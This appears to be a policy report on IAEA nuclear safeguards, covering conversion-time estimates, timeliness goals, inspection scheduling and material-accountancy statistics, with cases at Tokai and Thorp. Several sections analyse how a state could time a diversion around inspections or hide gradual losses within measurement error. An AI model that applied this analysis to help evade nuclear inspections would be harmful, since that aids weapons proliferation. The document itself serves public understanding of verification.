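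The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, consulted five federal agencies and eleven outside experts about the estimate. GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) reported wide disagreement about how quickly a country could build such a plant. It concluded that four to six months was "not highly probable" but credible under some circumstances, which according to Gilinsky and colleagues included having an experienced group of reprocessing engineers and operators. The agencies thought a country would run a substantial risk of detection, although GAO had limited access to information on this and noted that detection methods had limits.

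In 1996 a team at Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, reached a similar result. The team designed a small plant and estimated that producing the first few kilograms of plutonium would take about eight months of preparation. Both estimates come from designs on paper, so neither shows how long a real team would spend fixing faults.

What the Oak Ridge estimate implies for conversion time depends on when the state builds the plant. If it diverts the fuel first and then starts construction, it needs more than four months, which is longer than the IAEA allows. But a state with a plan would build the plant first. It could then divert the fuel, wait about a week for the first metal and spend another 7 to 10 days shaping it:

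7 days + 7 to 10 days = 14 to 17 days

This is about half the lower end of the IAEA's range, and it follows from the IAEA's own assumption that the plants already exist. It also shows that the 7 to 10 days Sokolski's table gives for spent fuel is too short, even if the Oak Ridge engineers were right. That figure makes sense only if the state starts with separated plutonium.

Real plants might well be slower, and the age of the fuel also matters. Operators usually let power reactor fuel cool for at least 180 days before reprocessing it, because newly discharged fuel is intensely radioactive and gives off a lot of heat. In 1944 and 1945, the United States reprocessed its first fuel after only 32 to 50 days of cooling, but that fuel had spent much less time in a reactor. For recently discharged fuel, cooling alone could therefore take most of the IAEA's one to three months, or longer. The IAEA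 uses the same range for fuel that has already cooled in a pond for ten years.

GAO said American policy was concerned mainly with the spread of legitimate reprocessing plants, and it did not think the possibility of quick, secret plants should determine whether the United States allowed reprocessing. Cochran's argument supports this focus, because a state with a legitimate plant would not need to build a secret one to separate its plutonium.

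### Low enriched uranium and the size of the plant

Plant size matters most for LEU, because enrichment takes up most of the time. How many separative work units (SWU) it takes depends on how much product the operator wants and on the share of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails. One unit is a kilogram SWU, although it measures work and not a mass of uranium. Since engineers rate an enrichment plant by the separative work it can do in a year, the basic calculation is simple:

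enrichment time ≈ separative work needed ÷ plant capacity

Cochran calculated the separative work needed to make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93.5%, with tails of 0.25%. It takes 5,422 kg SWU starting from natural uranium and 1,769 kg SWU starting from uranium enriched to 4%, which is typical of fresh power reactor fuel. (The standard formula gives about 1,796 for the second figure.) A state that starts with reactor fuel needs about a third as much work because the fuel supplier has already done the rest. Cochran treats 25 kg of HEU as one SQ, but the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, so both figures should be about 7% higher, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

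Princeton University researchers Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) made a similar calculation in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* for a commercial plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes SWU a year, enough to supply about 30 large reactors. They estimated that producing one SQ of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes SWU from natural uranium, or 1.2 tonnes SWU from uranium enriched to 5%. The second figure is lower than Cochran's partly because they start from slightly richer uranium. In the ideal case, the plant could make about nine SQs a day from 5% uranium. A month's production of reactor fuel would provide enough feed for about 80 SQs, which the plant could produce in nine days.

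The researchers call this calculation "highly idealized". In their more realistic scenarios, the rate of production falls by about half, and the same stock of LEU yields only about a sixth as much weapons-grade uranium. The operator also has to rearrange the plant before it can produce any. They describe even these scenarios as no more than a guide to the main factors. Still, half of nine SQs a day is more than four. The HEU would be in the form of a compound, so the state would need another one to three weeks to turn it into components. Apart from the time spent rearranging the plant, the whole process could take less than a month, while the IAEA allows at least three months.

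The IAEA's range fits a much smaller plant. Dividing the Princeton figures for separative work by plant capacity gives the ideal enrichment time for one SQ:

| Plant capacity (tonnes SWU a year) | From natural uranium | From 5% LEU |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 500 | 4 days | 1 day |
| 5 | 1 year | 3 months |

A plant with a capacity of 5 tonnes SWU a year would take between three months and a year, depending on the feed. These times match the two ends of the IAEA's range, but the glossary does not derive the range this way, and the match may be a coincidence. It still gives a rough idea of the plant size for which the estimate would be right, about 1/800 of the capacity of the large commercial plant.

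The estimate for LEU is also the only one of the four that has changed. In 1980, SAGSI's estimate for all uranium below 20% was "order of one year", and in 1985 the IAEA still gave one year for natural uranium. By 2001 the range was three to twelve months. The spread of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes, could explain the change. Older plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. In a review that Cochran quotes, the physicist Marvin Miller wrote that a diffusion plant typically takes months to reach full production after it changes what it makes, while a centrifuge plant takes hours.

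Cochran accepts the new lower end of three months but considers twelve months too long. He argues that the time could be weeks to months if a state has a small secret enrichment plant or rapidly converts a declared one to make HEU. This argument is strong for states with commercial enrichment plants, such as Germany and the Netherlands. It is weaker for most other states, which would first need a secret plant, and a small one could take many months. It does not apply to thorium, because that route does not involve enrichment.

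The IAEA also gives the same range of three to twelve months for uranium enriched to just under 20% as for natural uranium, which makes this HALEU look further from a weapon than it is. At that enrichment, about nine tenths of the separative work is already done, according to the earlier figures from Australia's foreign ministry. A plant that needed a year to make one SQ of HEU from natural uranium could therefore finish the remaining tenth in about five weeks.

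Cochran notes that much lower SQs could significantly shorten conversion times, and the effect would be greatest for enrichment, where the work is proportional to the amount of product. If a bomb needed only 3 kg of uranium-235, as he and Paine proposed, the same plant could enrich enough for one about eight times faster. Shaping the metal would probably take almost as long.

The IAEA can account for such differences without changing the table. In acquisition path analysis, its staff work out the steps by which a particular state could obtain one SQ of metal, and they consider the state's nuclear plants and technical abilities when planning inspections there. In one example from the 2022 glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the product to metal at a hidden site. For a state with a large enrichment plant, such an analysis could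 give a conversion time of weeks for LEU, although the published table gives three to twelve months for every state.

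## Timeliness goals and the inspection schedules they produce

To plan a year's inspections, the IAEA has to turn conversion times into dates. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA said that detection time should roughly match conversion time. It then set a target for each category of material, the timeliness goal:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct use material, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
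| Unirradiated direct use material, as compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Irradiated direct use material | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Indirect use material | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Each timeliness goal sets the maximum interval between inspections. If a state diverts material just after inspectors leave, they cannot detect it until their next visit, so a one-month goal requires monthly visits.

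For irradiated direct use material and for indirect use material, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. A state that took that long would be finishing its components as the inspectors arrived, and a faster one would already have them. For unirradiated direct use material, the goal is longer than even the longest conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal could finish its components in 7 to 10 days and still have about three weeks before the next inspection.

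Matching the conversion time for metal would take 37 to 52 visits a year, which safeguards agreements barely allow. The IAEA counts inspection effort in person-days, one for each day an inspector spends at a plant. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the limit on routine inspections at a reactor or a sealed store is 50 person-days a year, so one inspector visiting for a day every week would exceed it.

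The ceiling is much higher at other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%:

person-days a year = 30 × √L, with a minimum of 450

L is the plant's stock or its yearly flow, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. This unit counts plutonium at its full weight but multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have a ceiling of about 2,680 person-days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day. Because inspectors can be at such a plant continuously, the gap between one month and 10 days matters most at reactors and stores that hold modest amounts of plutonium or fresh HEU.

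### Yearly inventories and interim visits

The IAEA's inspection goal for each plant has two parts. The quantity component covers a whole material balance period, the time between two full inventories, which is usually about a year. The operator lists and measures all the nuclear material in the plant, and inspectors check the result to rule out the loss of one SQ or more, whether abrupt or gradual. On its own, a yearly inventory could reveal a diversion almost a year late.

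Under the timeliness component, inspectors also visit between yearly inventories to look for an abrupt diversion of one SQ or more. These interim visits can be shorter than a yearly inventory because inspectors do not need to close the plant's books. In 2022 the IAEA widened its definition of abrupt diversion, which can now include a smaller amount if it is a large fraction of the plant's stock.

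Interim visits give less protection against gradual removal. A state that took 2 kg of plutonium a month could pass three monthly visits before the total loss reached one SQ. If it also kept each removal within the plant's measurement error, inspectors might not find the loss until the yearly inventory, up to eight months after the state had enough for a bomb. The timeliness goals therefore limit the delay in detection only for material removed all at once.

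The Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, prescribe what inspectors should check at each type of plant, how often and how thoroughly. The IAEA defines thoroughness as the chance of finding a diversion, which it sets at 20%, 50% or 90% depending on the material and the purpose of the visit. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that direct use material gets the higher probabilities. Inspectors can therefore visit on schedule and still have a substantial chance of missing a diversion.

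### A year of visits in an invented state

Suppose a state has three nuclear facilities. Its research reactor keeps 40 kg of fresh 90%-enriched uranium fuel in a storeroom. Its power reactor has several years of spent fuel in a pond. Its fuel plant makes 100 tonnes of 4.5%-enriched uranium fuel a year for the power reactor and for export.

The research reactor's fresh fuel contains 36 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.4 SQs, and so comes under the one-month goal. The spent fuel contains plutonium and comes under the three-month goal. If inspectors use each yearly inventory as one of the visits that the timeliness goal requires, the schedule looks like this:

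| Plant | Timeliness goal | Yearly inventory | Interim visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | 1 month | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Power reactor | 3 months | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| LEU fuel plant | 1 year | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole state | | 3 | 14 | 17 |

The research reactor has the least uranium but takes up most of the visits, because its material is the quickest to turn into a bomb. If the operator loaded all of the fresh fuel into the reactor, it would become irradiated material, which falls under the three-month goal, and the reactor would need only four visits a year.

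Visits to the fuel plant take longer, however, because measuring its powder and pellets takes much more time than counting fuel elements. The yearly ceiling for such plants is 100 + 0.4 × L person-days. The plant's 100 tonnes of fuel is about 200 effective kilograms (L), so inspectors could spend up to 181 person-days there, compared with 50 at the research reactor. The IAEA said in 2014 that these ceilings are often much higher than it needs.

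The agreements also contain a rule that fits the goals badly. Where neither the stock nor the yearly flow exceeds 5 effective kilograms, the IAEA may make at most one routine inspection a year. One SQ of HEU at exactly 20% enrichment is 125 kg of uranium:

125 kg × 0.2² = 5 effective kilograms

A research reactor with this amount of fresh fuel would have a one-month timeliness goal but could receive at most one routine inspection a year. This limit doesn't apply to the invented reactor, because its 40 kg at 90% enrichment count as 32 effective kilograms. The limit dates from the 1971 model agreement, six years before SAGSI proposed its figures.

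### The chance that a visit comes in time

A visit gives useful warning only if it happens before the state has finished. Suppose that conversion takes 10 days, that inspectors come every 30 days, and that they notice any loss as soon as they arrive. If the diversion happens at a random moment, the chance that a visit falls within the next 10 days is

10 ÷ 30 = 1/3

But a government would time the removal around inspections, since it knows when the inspectors were last there and can work out when they will return. If it takes the material just after they leave, the chance of a visit within 10 days is zero.

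Inspectors can remove this advantage by making their visits unpredictable. Suppose that they come once every 30 days on average, but that a visit is equally likely on any day, regardless of when the last one was. The chance of at least one visit within 10 days is then

1 − exp(−10/30) ≈ 28%

This is slightly lower than one in three, but the state cannot reduce it by careful timing. The same calculation for other conversion times shows what inspectors gain and lose:

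| Conversion time | Fixed visits, random diversion | Fixed visits, diversion just after a visit | Random visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23% | 0% | 21% |
| 10 days | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| 21 days | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Random visits help most when conversion is fast. When conversion takes 90 days, monthly visits on fixed dates are certain to catch the state in time, while random ones leave a 5% chance that no inspector comes during those 90 days. The gap between random visits also has no upper limit. A sensible schedule therefore combines the two. The model agreement permits this by allowing the IAEA, as a supplementary measure, to make a portion of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

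The formula works only if the visits are unpredictable, so that a second visit could come the day after the first. If inspectors instead picked one random day in each calendar month, a state visited on the 2nd would know that they would not return until the next month.

Random timing also does not make up for a shortage of visits. Against a 10-day conversion, inspectors would need about 25 random visits a year for a 50% chance of arriving in time, and about 84 for a 90% chance. Twelve visits a year would give only a 28% chance, but even that could deter a government that would otherwise face no risk. The risk also grows with each diversion. At the same rate of twelve visits a year, a state that diverted one SQ on each of three occasions, with 10 days of work each time, would have a 63% chance of receiving a visit during at least one of those 10-day periods.

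The IAEA uses similar reasoning in its 2022 glossary, which defines selection probability for events as the chance that inspectors carry out a suitable check while evidence is still detectable. This depends on how often they check and how long the evidence lasts. The chance that they recognise what they see is a separate identification probability. If inspectors had a 28% chance of arriving in time and a 90% chance of recognising the diversion, their overall chance of detecting it would be about 25%.

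How long evidence lasts is separate from how long conversion takes. Fuel missing from a storeroom will still be missing a year later, so inspectors who come too late to prevent a bomb can at least find out that someone took it. But if a state misuses a plant for two weeks and then returns it to normal, late inspectors may find very little.

### Short-notice and unannounced inspections

The IAEA must give a state at least 24 hours' notice of an ordinary routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. A week is too short for the state to undo the conversion of fuel into metal, but it may be long enough to return fuel it had removed or hide a change to a plant. The IAEA has therefore developed two kinds of visit for places where notice would especially help a state cheat.

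Short-notice random inspections were designed for fuel fabrication plants, and the invented state's plant shows why they are useful. Its yearly output contains about 60 SQs of LEU, most of which has left by the time inspectors arrive for the yearly inventory. They can check what is in the plant that day, but for the rest they depend heavily on records. Two plants could also cheat together by lending each other material, so that inspectors count the same uranium twice. The IAEA can prevent this by inspecting both plants at about the same time, but this takes more staff.

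With short-notice random inspections, the operator reports its receipts, stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, typically every day. The entries are time-stamped, and the operator cannot retract them. Inspectors arrive on a random date and compare the latest entries with what is in the plant. Because the operator must report before it knows whether anyone will check, every shipment has some chance of being inspected, even though inspectors see only a few.

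Limited-frequency unannounced access applies to gas centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. Their material is LEU, which has a timeliness goal of one year, but a large plant could in principle make enough HEU for a bomb within days once the operator had rearranged it. Inspectors need to see the cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), but operators want to protect the technology, so as a compromise inspectors get access at short notice on a limited number of occasions. They can look for changes to the equipment, measure radiation, take samples and check seals.

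If a state could rearrange such a plant, make one SQ of HEU and restore the plant in 10 days, one random visit a year would have about a 3% chance of falling within those days. With 12 random visits a year, the chance that at least one would do so rises to 28%, but inspectors would still depend heavily on what they could detect afterwards.

These schemes need the cooperation of states and operators, and by the end of 2013 they were far from universal. The IAEA counted short-notice schemes at 46 plants in 13 states, and arrangements for effective unannounced inspections at 50 plants in 23 states. It was also receiving data remotely from 278 camera and radiation systems in 22 states. Remote monitoring can shorten the time between checks without more travel if someone examines the data promptly.

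### From common intervals to targets for each state

The three timeliness goals have never been absolute. In 2001 the IAEA applied them to states without an Additional Protocol in force and to states for which it had not drawn the broader conclusion. It allowed longer goals for other states, because a state with no hidden plants would first have to build some, but it gave no figures.

The IAEA called this combination of measures integrated safeguards and presented the framework to its Board in 2002. Inspectors would make fewer or less thorough checks at some declared plants and use the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared ones. For example, if the IAEA extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to a year, the invented state's power reactor would need one visit a year instead of four.

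This saving depends on inspectors noticing a new secret reprocessing plant, which becomes more important than noticing missing fuel when visits are a year apart. If the Oak Ridge engineers were right that a country could build a small plant in four to six months, a state with no hidden plant at one yearly visit could have bomb components before the next. GAO doubted that construction would go so fast, and the builders would also have to avoid attracting attention.

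Since 2004 the IAEA has used the term state-level concept for a broader version of this idea, in which it plans safeguards around a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Its staff first identify the state's possible routes to a bomb, which they call acquisition path analysis, and then set technical objectives for detecting the steps on each route. In the 2014 document's example, the route runs from spent fuel through a shielded laboratory at a declared research reactor to plutonium metal. Inspectors could check the fuel and visit the laboratory, and analysts could search open sources for signs of conversion work.

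For each objective, the IAEA sets a performance target, such as a probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain time. The target determines how often inspectors visit and how much they check. The resulting approach for the state, and the yearly plan based on it, are internal IAEA documents.

The target probability of timely detection can greatly change the inspection schedule. Suppose that inspectors visit a spent fuel pond at random and notice any loss when they arrive. A 90% chance of arriving within 90 days of a loss would take about nine visits a year. A 50% chance would take about three, and a 20% chance fewer than one. Four visits a year on fixed dates would meet all these targets, but the state would know when to expect inspectors.

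The definition of detection time also changed. In 2001 it was the longest delay that inspectors should allow. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines it as an estimate of how long inspectors have to notice a step on a state's route to a bomb, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the route. Because the estimate depends on how long a particular state would need, it could be shorter for a country with a large enrichment plant and longer for one that cannot separate plutonium.

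The new entries on detection time and the inspection goal do not give the three figures, but the common goals remain. The entry on inspection frequency still mentions "timeliness detection goals", and the entry on conversion time links it to the timing requirements in the Safeguards Criteria. The 2014 document lists the three figures as part of the Criteria. They were still in use in July 2025, when the agency told Iran that its goal for HEU was one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A footnote in that report describes timeliness goals as performance targets, so the IAEA now uses the two ideas together.

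### Flexibility and the common standard

The main argument for flexibility is that inspectors are scarce. In the five years before the 2014 document, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14% and the number of plants and other locations grew by 136, without a matching increase in the IAEA's resources. The agency argued that inspectors should pursue technical objectives instead of "mechanistically" working through a list of activities. The same visit could be much more useful in one country than in another.

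More recent figures show how thinly the IAEA spreads its effort. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025. That averages about 16 per state, one fewer than the invented state would need for its three plants, although many real states have little or no nuclear material. Inspectors also had nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the whole agency's budget at €384 million, which also pays for work unrelated to safeguards, such as nuclear safety and technical assistance.

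Only a minority of states qualify for the longer intervals. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others. The total was also 75 the year before, when the IAEA reached the conclusion for Morocco for the first time. A state can lose this status, because the IAEA reviews it every year. Ukraine was among the 53 states with integrated safeguards in 2014, but the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for it in 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of its material.

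The IAEA said in 2014 that the Safeguards Criteria would remain the main basis, with some flexibility, for work at declared plants in states without the broader conclusion. This partly addresses the concern that tailored schedules would weaken the common standard. Governments had enough questions about the plans in 2013 that the Board asked for a second document, and IAEA staff held six technical meetings with member states while preparing it.

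The state-level concept raises a concern about equal treatment. Under the Criteria, two countries with the same plants and material get the same inspections. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA also considers six factors: the state's safeguards agreement and the IAEA's conclusion about the state, its nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting, the measures inspectors can use there, its cooperation, and the IAEA's past experience there. The IAEA says it assesses these factors objectively, excludes political considerations and follows the same procedures for every state with the same type of agreement. Some of the factors still require judgement. A government that planned to cheat would have good reason to file its reports on time and welcome inspectors, so past cooperation is weak evidence on its own.

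The IAEA has a good reason to keep its detailed inspection schedules internal, since publishing them would help states avoid inspectors. But this secrecy makes these assurances harder to test. Outsiders cannot tell whether the IAEA chose a 50% target because of the state's technical limits or because it could not afford the visits needed for 90%. The 2014 document says that the IAEA will look for further reductions in routine inspections where consistent with effective safeguards, which suggests that it expected flexibility to reduce the total number of visits.

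The one-month, three-month and one-year goals are crude, and the one-month goal for metal is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of theaterial's conversion time. But the goals are public, so when the IAEA told Iran that an inspection was overdue, other governments could compare the date of the last inspection with a figure that also applied to other countries. The IAEA could keep this advantage by publishing the longest interval between inspections that it would accept for each category of material in any state, while keeping the dates of its visits secret.

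## How an inspection finds missing material, and where it cannot

A timely inspection is useful only if the inspectors notice the loss, and their chances of noticing it depend mostly on the form of the material. Inspectors can count fuel elements, but they have to measure powder and liquid. At a large plant, the error in those measurements can be many times the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

### What inspectors do on a visit

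Inspectors first calculate how much material the plant should hold by taking the amount they last confirmed, adding what has arrived since and subtracting what has left. They also compare the operator's accounts with its operating records and with the state's reports to the IAEA.

Inspectors then check the material itself. The operator provides a list of items, and inspectors count them, read their identification numbers and choose some at random to measure. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that a detector can pick up through a container, which lets inspectors make many measurements while leaving the item intact. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can observe from above the pond. For a more precise result, they weigh a container and send a small sample of its contents to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria.

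Inspectors need both quick and precise methods because a state could empty a few containers or take a little from many. A simple radiation check will reveal an empty container, but only a careful measurement will reveal one that is 2% short.

The IAEA uses a formula to decide how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the risk inspectors are willing to accept of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain one SQ. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified item they check.

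Suppose a pond holds 500 spent fuel assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power reactor. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, equates one SQ of plutonium with about two such assemblies. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing or fake assembly, inspectors would have to check

500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/2)) ≈ 342

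The invented state's research reactor is much easier to inspect. If its 40 kg of fresh fuel consists of 100 equal elements, the state would have to take 70 of them to obtain one SQ, so inspectors would need to check only four.

Checking 342 assemblies every three months would be slow, so inspectors also rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, lids and containers that keep material in place, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened them. The simplest seals are loops of wire or optical fibre with a unique marking, while electronic ones record every opening and closing. Surveillance cameras record movements between visits. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nothing unexpected, inspectors can rely on their earlier count and measure less. For example, if a reactor core has stayed under seal since the last inventory, inspectors don't check the fuel inside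 until the operator next opens the core.

A broken seal does not prove diversion, because a worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors have to count and measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

### Plants that handle powder and liquid

Most reactors and fuel stores are what the IAEA calls item facilities, where all the material stays in identifiable units. If the list shows 500 fuel assemblies and the pond contains 499, either an assembly is missing or someone has made a clerical mistake. Reprocessing, enrichment and fuel fabrication plants are bulk handling facilities, which process material as liquid, gas, powder or large numbers of small pellets. Their records and measurements almost never agree exactly.

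The difference is the material unaccounted for:

MUF = starting inventory + receipts − shipments − final inventory

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg has a MUF of 10 kg. That is more than one SQ, but it could easily be a measurement error. Some plutonium also stays in pipes, filters and other equipment as hold-up, which operators mostly have to estimate. MUF can also be negative, when measured shipments and ending stock add up to more than starting stock and receipts.

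Inspectors judge whether a discrepancy is suspicious by comparing it with sigma (σ), the standard deviation that MUF would have from measurement error alone. The IAEA's benchmark for sigma is 1% of the material at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.5% at a plutonium fuel plant, 0.3% at a uranium fuel plant and 25% for stored waste.

Inspectors treat MUF as significant if it exceeds z × σ. They choose z to fix the false alarm probability, and a value of 1.645 gives 5%. If someone has removed an amount M, the possible values of MUF centre on M instead of zero. The chance that MUF exceeds the threshold is then

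P = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A loss much larger than sigma will almost certainly trigger an alarm, while a much smaller one will hardly affect the result.

Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balances its books once a year with a 1% error. Sigma is 80 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss of one SQ is

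P = Φ(8/80 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545) ≈ 6%

This is barely higher than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to reach 3.29 × σ, or about 263 kg (33 SQs).

The same calculation gives very different results for other plants:

| Plant, with one balance a year | Sigma | Chance of detecting one SQ | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
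| Large reprocessing plant, 8,000 kg of plutonium | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg (33 SQs) |
| Small reprocessing plant, 300 kg of plutonium | 3 kg | 85% | 10 kg (1.2 SQs) |
| Fuel plant, 100 tonnes of 4.5% LEU | 13.5 kg of uranium-235 | Over 99% | 44 kg of uranium-235 (0.6 SQ) |

The plant in the second row has roughly the output of a German plant at Karlsruhe that closed in 1990, and the third row is the invented state's fuel plant. Accountancy works well for the fuel plant because measurements there are more accurate and one SQ of LEU contains 75 kg of uranium-235. The large reprocessing plant has the same percentage error as the small one, but 1% of its plutonium is enough for ten bombs.

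Lyman argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, much as airline passengers accept stricter security checks. This would achieve little at the large plant if it did its material accounting only once a year. With a false alarm probability of 20%, the chance of detecting one missing SQ would rise to only 23%, so an alarm would give inspectors almost no evidence that an SQ was missing.

### Balancing the books more often

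Measuring a smaller flow each time works better. If the plant balanced its books every month, about 667 kg would pass through between balances, sigma would fall to about 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting the abrupt loss of one SQ would rise to 33%.

Operators cannot stop and clean out a large plant every few days. Lyman notes that a full physical inventory takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by measuring or estimating the material inside the equipment while the plant runs. James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on reprocessing safeguards, argued in Physics and Society (1990) that operators could do this every few days. Most of the plutonium in a running plant sits in buffer tanks, where operators can determine the volume and concentration of the solution. Lovett also thought that the 1% error was out of date and that 0.3% was a reasonable estimate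 of what plants could achieve.

Both improvements would make a large difference to the chance of detecting an abrupt loss of one SQ:

| Time between balances | Chance with 1% error | Chance with 0.3% error |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6% | 9% |
| One month | 33% | 99% |
| 10 days | 98% | Over 99% |

These figures are optimistic because they include only errors in measuring the flow. Each balance also includes errors in estimating the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of the period, and these do not shrink as the period gets shorter. If each estimate had an independent standard error of 5 kg, the chance of detection for a 10-day balance with a 1% flow error would fall from 98% to about 29%.

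More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest operator would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Keeping the yearly chance at 5% would require a higher threshold, which would lower the chance of detecting the loss of one SQ in the month it happens from 33% to about 8%. With a 0.3% measurement error, the chance of detection would still be about 91%, so accuracy matters even more when tests are frequent.

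The hardest problem is measurement bias, an error that stays the same from one measurement to the next. Random errors partly cancel out, so twelve independent monthly errors of 6.7 kg combine to a sigma of only about 23 kg for the year (6.7 × √12). But if an instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors add up to 80 kg, the same as with one balance a year. Monthly balances would then not help inspectors recognise the loss of one SQ spread over the year.

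Operators can reduce bias by checking their instruments against known standards, but some usually remains. Inspectors can also use a statistical test that Lovett recommended to check whether the running total of MUF has started to rise faster. A constant bias makes the total rise steadily, while a sudden removal makes it jump. The test is less useful if the bias changes, and a slow loss present from the start would look much like bias.

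Lovett cited an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that near-real-time accountancy with a 1% error could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year. The simple formula gives only 5 kg for a week's flow, probably because it leaves out the errors in estimating what is inside the plant. Even so, 24 kg would be far better than the 250 kg goal the IAEA then accepted for a large plant. Lovett believed that reducing the error to 0.3% should make the 8 kg goal achievable.

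### The argument that large plants cannot meet the goals

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research and advocacy group, Marvin Miller of MIT concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that a loss at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, then planned for northern Japan, would have to exceed 246 kg, or more than 30 SQs, for accountancy to detect it with 95% confidence. This is close to the result for the illustrative plant because Miller used the same 1% error and yearly balance.

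The IAEA did not really dispute the arithmetic. It had adopted a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements could achieve at each plant. Lovett explained in Physics and Society that the agency decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten this standard, reasoning that this would penalise operators for improving their measurements. The IAEA later stopped using the standard, and Lyman suggests that dropping it may have concealed how poorly accountancy performed.

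Lyman returned to Miller's argument in 2005 and found little sign of progress. His main evidence was that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1%. But the IAEA set that benchmark in the 1970s and has never revised it, so it is weak evidence of how accurately newer plants can measure. Lyman's examples from real plants are more convincing.

The clearest example comes from a plant at Tokai, Japan, that made mixed-oxide fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, plutonium powder began to build up in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle the material. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos specialists on an instrument to measure the deposits in place, but its results were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of this plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurement uncertainty was more than 10 kg, so the IAEA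 could not rule out the loss of one SQ with 95% confidence.

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut down the plant and spent $100 million clearing out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

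This suggests that most of the missing plutonium had been inside the plant all along. But the IAEA's goal was to detect a diversion within a month, and it took more than two years after the disclosure to establish that a large diversion probably hadn't happened. If someone had taken 8 kg, a well-prepared state could have made it into bomb components within three weeks. The inspectors had noticed the discrepancy, but they had no quick way to explain it and no power to make PNC open its equipment.

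Tokai also had a reprocessing plant, where the problem was closer to measurement bias. In January 2003 Japan reported that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than reactor operators estimated they had sent. The gap was about 25 SQs, or nearly 3% of the total. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questioned how anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

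Part of the gap has a fairly innocent explanation. Reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their fuel contains rather than measuring it directly. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that studies of the plant's records found biases specific to each type of reactor. The IAEA later developed a way to compare data from the fuel manufacturer and the reprocessing plant without relying on the reactor's calculations. The 206 kg is therefore poor evidence of theft, but it shows how large a persistent error can become over 25 years.

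An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, came closer to a real test of detection. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 SQs, into a contained part of the plant, and no one noticed for eight months. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards staff found the first sign, an unexplained difference in the accounts, and it took another month to confirm the leak. The operator, BNFL, had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at Thorp.

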